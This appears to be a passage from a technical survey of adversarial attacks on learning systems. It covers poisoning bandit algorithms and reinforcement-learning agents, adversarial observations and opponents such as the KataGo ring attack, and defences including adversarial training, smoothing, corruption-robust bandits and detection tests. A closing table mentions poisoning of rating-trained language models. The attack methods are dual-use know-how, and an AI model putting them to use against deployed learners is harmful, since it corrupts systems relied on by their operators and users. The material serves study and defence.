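Hosseini and colleagues propose that the developer shuffle part of the log before running the bandit algorithm. UCB then processes the images in a different order, so the inequalities no longer describe the averages it calculates. Shuffling half the log greatly reduced the success rate, and shuffling three-quarters reduced it further, but neither stopped the attack completely.

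### What would work without the loop

If LinUCB stopped learning, multiplying contexts would not change its choices, because that attack depends entirely on the feedback loop. The attack on one visitor is ordinary evasion and would work just as well. The neural attack would still cause mistakes in the attacked rounds but could no longer affect the others. The overnight attack needs one update, but the new rule need not influence what data the site collects next.

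An altered reward model could also mislead a developer who compares the average scores of all the stored images instead of using a bandit algorithm. If the images have enough dimensions, a small change in the weights can reverse the order of those averages for the same reason. Shuffling would not help this developer, because the averages do not depend on the order of the images. Shuffling helps against the attack on UCB only because early scores determine which images UCB selects next.

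## Reinforcement learning: when a choice also changes the situation

On the news site, the article shown to one visitor has no effect on who visits next, but a move in a board game or a turn of a steering wheel affects what comes next. Reinforcement learning deals with such problems and usually models them as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent (the system that acts) observes a state, such as the position on the board, and picks an action. It then receives a reward, and the process moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy maps states to actions, and a good policy earns a high total reward over a whole run, or episode. A bandit problem is the special case with a single state. In a contextual bandit problem, the situation varies, but the algorithm's choices don't affect it.

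When actions change the state, errors can compound. If an attacker alters one of 1,000 images, a classifier mislabels at most one more image. But if one altered input makes a walking robot fall at step 10 of 1,000 and the robot cannot get up, it loses 99% of its reward. The attacker can also choose when to attack, which matters because some steps affect the reward far more than others.

### Altering what a finished policy observes

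The first attacks of this kind were adapted directly from image classification. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the gradient-sign step to trained policies for four Atari video games. A game frame has no correct label, so they treated the action the policy already preferred as the correct one and changed the image to make that action less likely.

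In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the agent's score by half or more. This change is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the image in that format would erase it. When large changes to a few pixels were allowed instead, one attack on the table-tennis video game Pong added a fake ball below the real one. Attacks computed on a separately trained policy also worked, though less well.

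Huang and colleagues altered every frame. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, altered only the frames that mattered. Their attacker computes

c(s) = probability of the most preferred action − probability of the least preferred action,

and attacks only when this difference reaches a threshold. In Pong, the difference is small while the ball is far from the paddle and large when the agent has to move up to reach it. The attacker then changes the image so that the agent picks its least preferred action and misses the ball. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them.

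Lin and colleagues also tried to lure agents to a chosen state. Their attacker samples 2,000 sequences of actions, uses a video-prediction model to estimate where each would lead, and refines the most promising ones. It then alters the current image so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the agent's new state. For target states fewer than 40 steps ahead, this worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. In the other two, enemies that moved at random made the predictions less accurate.

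These agents had no defences. Researchers have since trained policies to resist altered observations, but they have also trained better attackers. Because a finished policy stays fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment and use reinforcement learning to find the most harmful changes to its observations. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes several attackers trained this way. It also cites a 2023 study by Korkmaz that found even the most robust Atari agents remained vulnerable to changes in certain directions that don't depend on the policy.

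Compounding errors also make robust policies harder to train. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training against a strong attacker can make the task unsolvable, so the agent learns nothing, while training against a weak one adds little robustness. Other researchers try to prove guarantees, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) reviews their work. A guarantee for a policy has to cover performance over a whole run, not only show that one decision stays the same.

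### Opponents that win by playing badly

Most attackers cannot edit the inputs to an agent's network, but they may be able to act in the same environment. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated robots that play simple contact games. In one, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The attacker controls the blocker and can see the runner's actions, but not its network. The blocker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the runner.

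The resulting blocker lies contorted on the ground and never stands up, yet the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1%, so an unfamiliar opponent was not enough to make the runner lose.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. The runner now beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, but it did worse than before against the normal blocker, which won 78% of games. The attack had therefore worked by changing what the runner observed.

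After the runner trained further against the adversarial blocker, the blocker's win rate fell to about 10%. A new adversary, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first originally had, but did so by tripping the runner up.

These robots were not very capable, so a better player might have been harder to fool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible sequences of moves.

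The attacker trains its own network in games against frozen copies of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, and when it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict the replies. It first plays early, weak versions of KataGo and moves on to stronger ones as it begins to win.

The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. Wang and colleagues blocked that attack with a simple rule and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

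The second adversary won 97% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo searched 10 million steps per move, which can take over an hour, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

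KataGo's network makes an error much like a classifier's when it evaluates whether the ring is safe, and the capture exploits that error. But the attacker benefits only if the game reaches such a position, which requires the attacker to play the moves that lead there and KataGo to build the ring.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and brought its win rate back up to 47% at 4,096 search steps.

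In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the error. The table gives win rates for the ring attack, using an adversary newly trained or adapted for each defended program.

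| Victim | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. A new adversary, trained from an early starting point against the nine-round version, won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. However, training on ring positions mostly taught KataGo to handle those rings. Slightly different ones still fooled it, though a human would find them no harder. At 512 search steps, the December 2023 version also lost 91% of games to an adversary with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

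Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. Finding new attacks to train on was the bottleneck and took 18 times as much computation as learning to beat them.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect player has no weakness to exploit, so a conflict between accuracy and robustness, like the one in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem, cannot explain these failures. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

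### Why a limit on the size of the change has no meaning here

The usual definition of robust error covers changes of at most ε to an original input. An attack on the Go program KataGo has no original input to change, because the attacker plays legal moves and KataGo receives the true position.

The limit is also meant to keep the correct answer the same, since a panda with slightly altered pixels is still a panda. In Go, a single stone can decide whether a whole group lives or dies, so two nearly identical positions may call for very different moves. The position in which KataGo loses may look nothing like an ordinary game, but the attacker reaches it through legal moves.

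Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness in three other ways: whether the program makes game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computation it takes to train an adversary that beats it, and whether it can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer. Like attack cost for bandits, the second measures how much an attack requires, but the attacker does the computation before the game and can then use the same trick in every game.

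### False rewards during learning

An attacker can also manipulate the rewards of an agent that is still learning. A false reward for an action in one state can change how the agent values earlier states, because the agent values an action by where it leads.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a corridor of five squares. Each move costs 0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 1. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is on the leftmost square. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After each step, it updates the value to

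(1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × highest value in the next state).

Here α is the learning rate and γ = 0.9 is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Without an attack, moving right from the leftmost square is worth about 0.385, while walking into the wall first and then heading for the goal is worth about 0.247.

Unlike the bandit attacks, this attack has a limit Δ on each change to a reward, much like the limit ε on an adversarial example. Changing every future reward by Δ shifts a value by at most Δ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10Δ. By raising one value and lowering the other, the attacker can close a gap of at most 20Δ. The gap here is about 0.14, so the attack must eventually fail if Δ is below about 0.007. Zhang and colleagues proved that it can succeed whenever Δ exceeds 0.13. In experiments it still worked at 0.1, so 0.13 is not the exact threshold.

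### The learner has to get there first

A bandit algorithm can pull any arm in any round. In reinforcement learning, the agent may need a long series of moves to reach the state where the attacker wants it to misbehave, and the attacker cannot falsify the value of an action the agent never tries.

Suppose the agent has two actions and picks one at random in 10% of steps, so it takes the action it doesn't prefer with probability 0.05 at each step. If the target state is four such actions away, the chance of taking them in a row is 1 in 160,000. If it is eight away, the chance is about 1 in 26 billion.

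Like the oracle attack on bandits, the simpler attack assigns a fixed false reward to each action in each state, then relies on the agent to learn from these rewards. The agent may have to try every action in every state, and with this kind of exploration, the number of steps needed can grow exponentially with the number of states.

The faster attack reacts to the agent's current values:

1. The attacker picks the target state farthest from the start.
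2. It falsifies rewards so that every move towards that state looks best, and the agent walks there by its own preference.
3. Once the agent is there, the attacker falsifies rewards until the agent prefers the target action.
4. It moves on to the next target state, without undoing what it has already achieved.

The attacker still needs the agent to explore to some extent. To reach a new target state, the agent may have to pass through an old one, where it now prefers an action that leads elsewhere. It gets past only if it happens to pick the right action while exploring, which has probability ε/A, where ε is the exploration rate and A is the number of actions. The time bound therefore contains the factor (A/ε)ᵏ for k target states. With two actions, each target state multiplies this factor by 20 if the agent explores in 10% of steps, and by 200 if it explores in 1%. More exploration makes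 a bandit algorithm harder to attack, but here it can speed up the attack.

In structured environments such as grids, the time grows only as a power of the number of states if there are few target states and the limit on each change is high. In the five-square corridor, over runs of 100,000 steps, the agent's values disagreed with the attacker's target for an average of 9,430 steps under the fixed attack and 30 under the reactive one. This comparison favors the reactive attack, which could change each reward by up to 1, while the fixed one could change it by only 0.2. But when both had a limit of 2, in corridors of 3 to 12 squares, the time still grew exponentially with the corridor's length for the best fixed attack and linearly for the reactive one. With a limit of 0.1, the reactive attack had no advantage.

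These figures measure the number of steps until the attacker succeeds, so they are not comparable with the figures for attacks on bandits, which measure the total change to the rewards.

### Changing where actions lead

An attacker may also be able to change what happens after an action. For example, a competitor could change a shop's stock levels by buying up its goods, without altering the shop's record of its profits. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) compares this kind of attack with changing rewards, for agents that maximise their average reward per step.

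An attacker who can change rewards by any amount can make any policy look best. Changing transitions does not always achieve this, because where an action leads makes no difference if every state gives the same rewards. When changing transitions can work, the attacker can make unwanted actions lead more often to the state with the lowest expected future reward.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that an attacker looking for the smallest change only has to make the target policy beat the policies that differ from it in one state. With 100 states and two actions, that is 100 policies out of 2¹⁰⁰. With the target actions left unchanged, their program solved a problem of this size in about a second.

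If an attacker leaves the target actions unchanged while the agent is still learning, the agent's low regret limits how often it departs from the target policy. This limits the total change the attacker has to make, as in the oracle attack on bandits. An attack that also falsifies the target actions can need a smaller change to the environment as a whole, but the attacker has to repeat that change at nearly every step. The two attacks differ in the same way as lowering the first article's rewards and raising the second's.

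### When no cheap attack exists

States can also protect against an attack in a way that has no equivalent on the news site. Suppose rewards cannot go below 0. The target action earns nothing and leads to room A or room B with equal probability, while the other action always leads to room B. The target policy then earns 0 in room A and 0.2 in room B, so the target action is worth 0.1 on average. Even if the attacker reports a reward of 0 for the other action, that action is worth at least 0.2 because it always leads to room B. To change this, the attacker would have to falsify rewards in room B, which the target policy visits in half of all episodes.

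*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a test for linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features. The attacker looks for false reward weights that leave the target action's reward unchanged in every state the target policy visits, but make every other action there worth less in total. If such weights exist, the attack succeeds against any learner with low regret using only o(T) corruption over T episodes. If none exist, even a standard learner withstands every attack limited to o(T) corruption. This condition reduces to the one behind the three-arm example for linear bandits when each episode has one step.

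They tried the test on three simulated control tasks. In one, the attacker wanted a two-legged robot to run backwards. The attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of the environments where the test predicted success, depending on the task, and failed in 88% to 93% of those where it predicted failure.

Real control tasks are not linear, so a neural network first had to learn a linear approximation of each. The same task tested as vulnerable in some trials and robust in others, depending on the approximation. The test therefore predicts what happens under a given approximation, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that it may not guarantee anything about the original task.

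### Finished victims and learning victims

Whether the victim is still learning determines which of these attacks work and how long their effects last.

| Attack | Is the victim learning? | What remains after the attack stops | Closest relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered observations | No | The state the agent is in, until the episode ends | Evasion of a classifier |
| Adversarial opponent | No | The state the agent is in, until the episode ends | Evasion, but with no limit on the input |
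| Falsified log of past rewards | Only from the log | The learned policy | Poisoning of a classifier's training data |
| False rewards or transitions during learning | Yes | The agent's values, and the choices they lead to | Reward attack on a bandit algorithm |

Unlike a classifier's mistake, a finished policy's mistake can spoil the rest of the episode, but it doesn't change the policy, so the next episode starts as before. An agent that is still learning carries any false values it has learned into later episodes, where they affect which states it visits and therefore what it can learn.

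Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it. Freezing rules out poisoning, but it gives an adversary a fixed target to train against indefinitely. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while the adversary is still searching for a weakness. The adversary would then have to keep up with a changing opponent, but if the victim learned from its games against the adversary, the adversary could use those games to poison it.

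## Defences, and which of them carry over

Defences for classifiers are mostly designed to keep a single prediction stable when its input changes slightly, whereas defences for bandit algorithms are designed to limit how much a given total of false reward can reduce performance over a whole run.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training, the method behind Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, solves a problem with two levels:

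minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ; x + δ, y),

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. For each batch of images, the training program takes several gradient-sign steps to find a damaging change within the ball. It then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered images their original labels.

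In the artificial problem by Tsipras and colleagues, each of the 900 weak features points to the right class by 0.1 on average, and the attacker can push it 0.2 the other way. Any weight a linear classifier puts on a weak feature therefore lowers its worst-case score by 0.1 per unit on average. Adversarial training sets all of those weights to zero and keeps the strong feature, which lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs from 99.9% to 95%.

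Real networks also lose accuracy on unaltered images when they are made robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of images attacked with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. On average, robust CIFAR-10 models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The difference was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries end in 2024, and its best accuracy on attacked images is only about a point above the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues reported that year.

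### Why many published defences failed

Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest tenth before the network processes the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the gradient-sign step doesn't change the image. The measured robust accuracy is high, although the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, or try random changes and keep those that lower the correct label's score.

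Researchers call this flaw gradient masking, and they call an attack designed to beat a particular defence an adaptive attack. Many developers tested their defences only with standard gradient attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes how Croce and Hein combined four attacks, one of which needs no gradients, into a standard test called AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 defended models and found that the published robust accuracy was often more than ten percentage points too high. Even TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some settings.

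RobustBench uses AutoAttack, so Bunzel's figures are more reliable than most older ones, though they are still upper limits.

### A proof for one image

Randomised smoothing is a defence whose robustness can be proved, rather than only tested against known attacks. To label an image, the program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value and classifies the noisy copy. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

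Suppose this label wins with probability p. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance r, all its noisy copies move by r as well. When r is small compared with σ, most of the new copies could equally have come from the original image. In the worst case, the label's probability falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. This is above 1/2 as long as r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. Within it, no attack can change the label, however clever.

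With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32, which is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing every value by 8/255 moves the image by 1.74. A radius of 0.32 guarantees the label only up to a change of about 1.5/255 in every value.

The program also has to estimate p. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, it can be 99.9% sure only that p exceeds 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. More noise would allow a larger radius but make the images harder to classify.

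### An allowance for the attacker's budget

Bandit algorithms can have a similar guarantee for a whole run if the operator knows a limit on the attacker's total budget. The simplest such algorithm works by elimination, pulling all remaining arms in turn and permanently dropping any arm that is almost certainly not the best.

Lykouris and colleagues made elimination robust by widening its confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues, in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, proved that this also works when the attacker sees each pull. The algorithm drops an arm when its average over N rewards trails the best by more than twice the uncertainty, which is

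√(log(2KT/δ) / N) + C/N

where C/N is the allowance for an attack budget of C.

On the news site, with two articles, 100,000 visitors and a failure probability δ of 0.05, the logarithm is 15.9. The first two rows of the table assume an observed gap of 0.1.

| | No allowance | Allowance for C = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Showings of each article before the second one drops out | 6,358 | 8,237 |
| Regret up to then | 636 | 824 |
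| Total change an attacker needs to make the first article drop out | 70 | 240 |

The allowance therefore adds 188 to the regret even if nobody attacks. (Both versions need many more showings than UCB did because the formula allows for any rewards between 0 and 1, while UCB was set for noise of only 0.1.) An attacker who uses all 50 to hide the gap delays the decision to about 9,100 showings. A total change of 21 gave UCB a regret of 9,990.

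The last row comes from the attack that makes the smallest total change to rewards while keeping them valid. It reports 0 for every showing of the first article and 1 for every showing of the second, which is the target. With the allowance, elimination drops the first article after 218 showings of each. Raising the target's rewards helps the attacker here because the attack can stop as soon as the better article is gone. The algorithm never brings back an article it has dropped, so an operator who sets the allowance too low can permanently lose the best one.

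### Phases for an unknown budget

When the operator does not know the budget, Wang and colleagues divide the run into phases. Each phase is twice as long as the one before and assumes half the attack budget, up to a cap. The averages start afresh in each phase, so false rewards from earlier phases no longer count. An earlier algorithm for linear bandits by Bogunovic and colleagues restarts its averages in the same way.

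For the news site, four of the phases look like this:

| Showings of each article in the phase | Assumed budget | Gap needed to drop an article |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 | 0.49 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 0.23 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 0.09 |

With no attack, the algorithm drops the second article at the end of the phase with 4,096 showings. By then it has shown that article 8,191 times.

In later phases, the budget the algorithm assumes may be too small, so an attacker can make it drop the best arm, but these phases are long, which limits the harm. In this example, the number of showings per article times the assumed budget is always 32,768, so the assumed budget falls below the true budget C only once each article gets more than 32,768/C showings. In such a phase, the attacker can shift the averages by less than C²/32,768 in total, so the algorithm can drop the best article only if the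 other is worse by less than that. Over 100,000 visitors, the loss is at most about 3C², or 1,200 for a budget of 20, which is the source of the C² in the regret bound.

### Defences that depend on an unseen draw

In the corruption model, the attacker has to act before the algorithm draws an arm, so the algorithm can protect itself by choosing at random. Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T elimination algorithms, called layers, and each layer keeps its own records. In each round, the algorithm draws layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the small remaining probability goes to layer 1. An attacker with a budget of 50 cannot know which layer will receive a false reward. Layer 6 runs in one round out of 64, so on average less than 1 unit of that budget enters its records.

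Layer 1 learns fast but is easy to fool. If false rewards make it drop the first article, it keeps showing the second. Once layer 6 finds that the second article is worse, it removes that article from all the faster layers too. Layer 1 then has no articles left, so the algorithm picks an article from the fastest layer that still has one.

This correction can come very late. With the published confidence widths, layer 6 must show each article more than 8,000 times before it can detect a gap of 0.1, and it runs so rarely that this takes over a million visitors. The wait grows in proportion to the layer's resistance, which is why the regret bound multiplies C by the ordinary regret.

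*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) avoids this multiplication with an algorithm called BARBAR, short for "Bad Arms get Recourse". BARBAR never drops an arm. At the start of each phase, it estimates every arm's gap using only data from the previous phase. It then draws arms at random so that an arm with estimated gap Δ gets about λ/Δ² pulls, where λ is a constant. An article that looks 0.5 worse than the best gets about 4λ pulls, and one that looks 0.1 worse gets about 100λ.

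Every arm therefore keeps producing genuine rewards, and a false estimate does not last. An attacker who changes the rewards by a total of C in a phase of N rounds can shift an estimate by roughly 2C/N. The next phase is usually about four times as long, so a learner that acts on that error loses a fixed multiple of C in reward. To keep the estimate wrong, the attacker has to change rewards again in each phase, over more rounds.

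The guarantee matters only in very long runs. With the constants in the proof, λ is about 8,800 on the news site. The first three phases show both articles equally often, and the first two last 17,600 and 70,300 visitors. Over 100,000 visitors, BARBAR would therefore do no better than choosing an article at random, and its regret would be 5,000. A practical version would need a much smaller λ.

BARBAR's regret bound also contains K × C instead of C, where K is the number of arms. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) traces the factor K to BARBAR's phase lengths, which depend on the estimated gaps. An attacker who makes the arms look alike can lengthen the next phase and so cause more bad pulls. The paper's version, BARBAT, fixes the phase lengths in advance and gives any spare pulls to the arm that looks best. Its added regret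 is of order C, the best possible for an algorithm with logarithmic ordinary regret. Another family of algorithms had already reached this order, but those algorithms solve an optimization problem in every round.

Hu and Chen also analyse sites that update only a few times. With T visitors and M updates, each unit of corruption can increase regret by up to about T^(1/(M+3)). For a million visitors and seven updates, that is about 4, ignoring constant factors.

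None of these algorithms keeps its guarantee in the attack model, because an attacker who sees the algorithm's random draw can save its whole budget for rounds that use the slow layer, or for BARBAR's rare pulls of an arm that looks bad.

### Linear bandits

False rewards do more harm in linear bandits when they come from an unusual context, because few other records bear on the same combination of weights. The algorithm by He and colleagues therefore counts rewards less when they come from contexts on which it has little data. This keeps its added regret to order d × C, where d is the number of weights and C is the attacker's budget. The earlier algorithm by Bogunovic and colleagues had a bound of order d^(3/2) × C. With ten weights and a budget of 1,000, the bounds are 10,000 and about 31,600, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

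If an opponent also sets the true rewards, Di and Gu's algorithm improves the earlier bound on ordinary regret by a factor of √d. Its estimator gives every option a radius that limits how far a false reward can move the estimate, instead of dividing each reward by the probability of the pull. When there are infinitely many options, the algorithm must replace them with a finite grid whose size grows exponentially with d, and nobody has found an efficient algorithm with the same regret.

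### Accepting a fixed loss

The impossibility theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee o(T) regret against every attacker with an o(T) budget. Zuo therefore uses a weaker guarantee, the competitive ratio. An algorithm has a competitive ratio of 1 − ε if its total true reward is at least (1 − ε) times what the best arm would earn, minus an amount that grows more slowly than T.

Zuo's "smoothed response" achieves this by exploring at a constant rate. It pulls each apparently worse arm with probability ρ = ε/K and otherwise pulls the arm that looks best. With two articles and ε = 0.02, it shows the apparently worse article to 1% of visitors forever. In a second version, the probability of pulling an arm falls gradually as its average falls, so an arm slightly behind the best gets more pulls than one far behind.

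On the news site, the first article would earn a total reward of 60,000 from 100,000 visitors, so a ratio of 0.98 allows a loss of 1,200. Without an attack, the smoothed response loses about 100, compared with about 10 for UCB. Over 10 million visitors, the smoothed response loses 10,000 and UCB loses about 15.

The protection also takes time, because the suppressed arm needs enough genuine rewards to outweigh the false ones. This takes on the order of C/(ρΔ) rounds, which for a budget of 50 is 50/(0.01 × 0.1) = 50,000 visitors.

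Zuo tested the method on two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.2, over 100,000 rounds. The attacker could change 1,000 of the better arm's rewards to 0. With more exploration, the learner found the better arm sooner but lost more reward afterwards. With ρ = 0.1, for example, the attacker's budget lasts about 20,000 rounds, and the better arm takes about 13,000 more to regain its lead. From then on, exploration lowers the expected reward by 0.03 per round. With ρ = 0.01, the budget would last beyond the end of the run.

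### Detecting false rewards

An operator could also look for signs of an attack. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a test that assumes an arm's genuine rewards all come from one distribution. After each pull, the algorithm records the range "average ± β(N)" for that arm, where β is the same confidence width that Jun and colleagues' attacker uses. It raises an alarm if any arm's ranges have no point in common. Without an attack, all the ranges contain their arms' true means with probability at least 1 − δ, so the chance of a false alarm during the whole run is at most δ.

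The test quickly detects Jun and colleagues' attack on epsilon-greedy. On the news site, the attacker may change the first article's first reward from 0.6 to −0.12, which gives a range from −0.43 to 0.19. If the next three rewards are 0.6 and the attacker does not change them, the average after four showings is 0.42, and its range, from 0.22 to 0.62, does not overlap the first.

But a more careful attacker can avoid the alarm. Suppose it leaves the first reward at 0.6, which gives a range from 0.29 to 0.91. It then changes the second reward to 0.2 and subtracts 0.2 from every later one. The average stays near 0.4, which is below the target's 0.5 and lies in all the ranges.

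Wang, Wang and Wang prove that an undetected attack on UCB or epsilon-greedy will probably fail if the first recorded reward exceeds the target's mean by more than β(1). On the news site, that reward would have to be above 0.81, which happens about 2% of the time. The test is more useful when the gap between the articles' means is large compared with the noise. With means of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, the first range would typically run from 0.59 to 1.21, and the test would detect an attack that pushed the average below 0.2.

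Even then, the attacker can subtract the same amount from every reward, starting with the first. The false rewards then look like genuine ones from an arm with a lower mean, as they do in the oracle attack, and no consistency test can distinguish them. Wang, Wang and Wang make the strong assumption that no one can control the first reward. They also don't settle what the algorithm should do after an alarm. On a real news site, interest in an article fades within days, and the test would flag that decline too.

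### Why training on altered inputs does not stop false rewards

Adversarial training needs correct labels, and a photograph of a panda keeps its correct label when an attacker alters the image. A bandit algorithm uses rewards to learn which action is best, so if an attacker falsifies the rewards, the algorithm has no correct label to train on.

A developer could instead simulate thousands of attacked sites and train a bandit algorithm to do well on them. But the impossibility theorem applies to every learning rule, including trained ones. If two sites produce the same recorded rewards, training cannot help the algorithm tell them apart. Training could still find a more cautious rule, similar to elimination with an allowance. The developer would have to choose the attack budget for the simulations, just as someone training a classifier has to choose ε.

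Adversarial training carries over to attacks that alter contexts. Once a site freezes its policy, adversarial training can make the policy stable under small changes to the context, as it does for a classifier. While the algorithm is still learning, it can reduce immediate mistakes but does not remove false contexts from the records.

### Why a certificate for each decision does not cover a run

Garcelon and colleagues' context attack would still work even if a news site could certify, for every visitor, that altering the context would not change its choice of article. The attack does its harm only through the records the algorithm learns from, so the algorithm could drift towards the target even if every decision passed its check.

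Limits on the change per round have a similar weakness. In the attack with known means, the changes averaged 0.0002 per visitor. Even a guarantee against changes of 0.01 in every round would not help if it covered only the current choice, because the attacker can concentrate its budget on a few rounds whose effects last. A useful guarantee has to limit the combined effect of all changes so far, as the C/N term in the widened intervals does.

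Bandit defences do not help much against evasion either, because the attacker alters each image separately and the classifier keeps no record that a later correct answer could repair. But the idea behind the layers, limiting each false record to a small part of the system, does help against poisoned training data. A developer can split a training set into 100 parts, train a classifier on each and let them vote. If 70 vote for "panda" and 30 for "gibbon", an attacker who altered fewer than 20 examples cannot have changed the result, because each example affects only one vote.

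### What robust statistics offers

Robust statistics studies estimates that a few bad records cannot move far. If an article has nine recorded rewards of 0.6 and one of −5, the average is 0.04 but the median is still 0.6. The Huber loss is a compromise between the average and the median. It squares small errors, as averaging does, but grows only linearly beyond a threshold, so a single extreme reward has limited influence.

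*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) uses this loss for linear bandits with context. Its method reduces the influence of rewards from unfamiliar contexts, as the method of He and colleagues does. For ordinary noise, its bound has the same order as theirs, d√T + d × C. The method also handles noise with frequent extreme values, but false rewards are then harder to tell from real ones. If the average of the squared noise is infinite and only the average of its 1.5th power is finite, each unit of false reward can add ten times as much to the bound over a million rounds as it would under ordinary noise.

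For classifiers, robust estimates help against poisoning because clean training examples usually outnumber the false ones. Robust estimates don't help against evasion, which doesn't change the training data.

For the median to protect a bandit algorithm, the share of false rewards has to be small for each arm separately. In the oracle attack on UCB, only 104 of 100,000 rewards (0.1%) are false, but they are all the rewards recorded for the first article. Their median and average are both 0.4, so replacing the average with the median leaves the article's estimated reward unchanged.

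If the attacker instead controls 5% of the visitors and cannot influence which article they get, about 5% of each article's rewards are false, however rarely the site shows that article. If all the false rewards are 0, the first article's average falls from 0.6 to 0.57, but its median falls only to 0.593.

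## Systems that learn from their users

Most of the attacks on bandit algorithms described so far have been demonstrated only in proofs and simulations. Whether they would work on a deployed system depends on what an outsider can change, whether the system's choices determine what data it collects, and how much it explores.

| System | What an outsider can change | Do its choices determine its data? | Does it explore? | Public evidence |
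|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender or ad system | Ratings, clicks, new items | Yes | Usually a little | Real fake reviews; steering only in simulations |
| Leaderboard of language models | Votes and prompts, sometimes the models entered | Partly | Yes, by pairing models almost at random | Simulated vote rigging |
| Language model trained on user ratings | Prompts and ratings | Yes, since users rate only the answers they get | Through random variation in its answers | Simulated poisoning, and one real failure without an attacker |
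| Model that learns within a prompt | Rewards in its record of past choices | Yes | Yes, as it learned to in training | Simulated attacks |

### Recommendation and advertising

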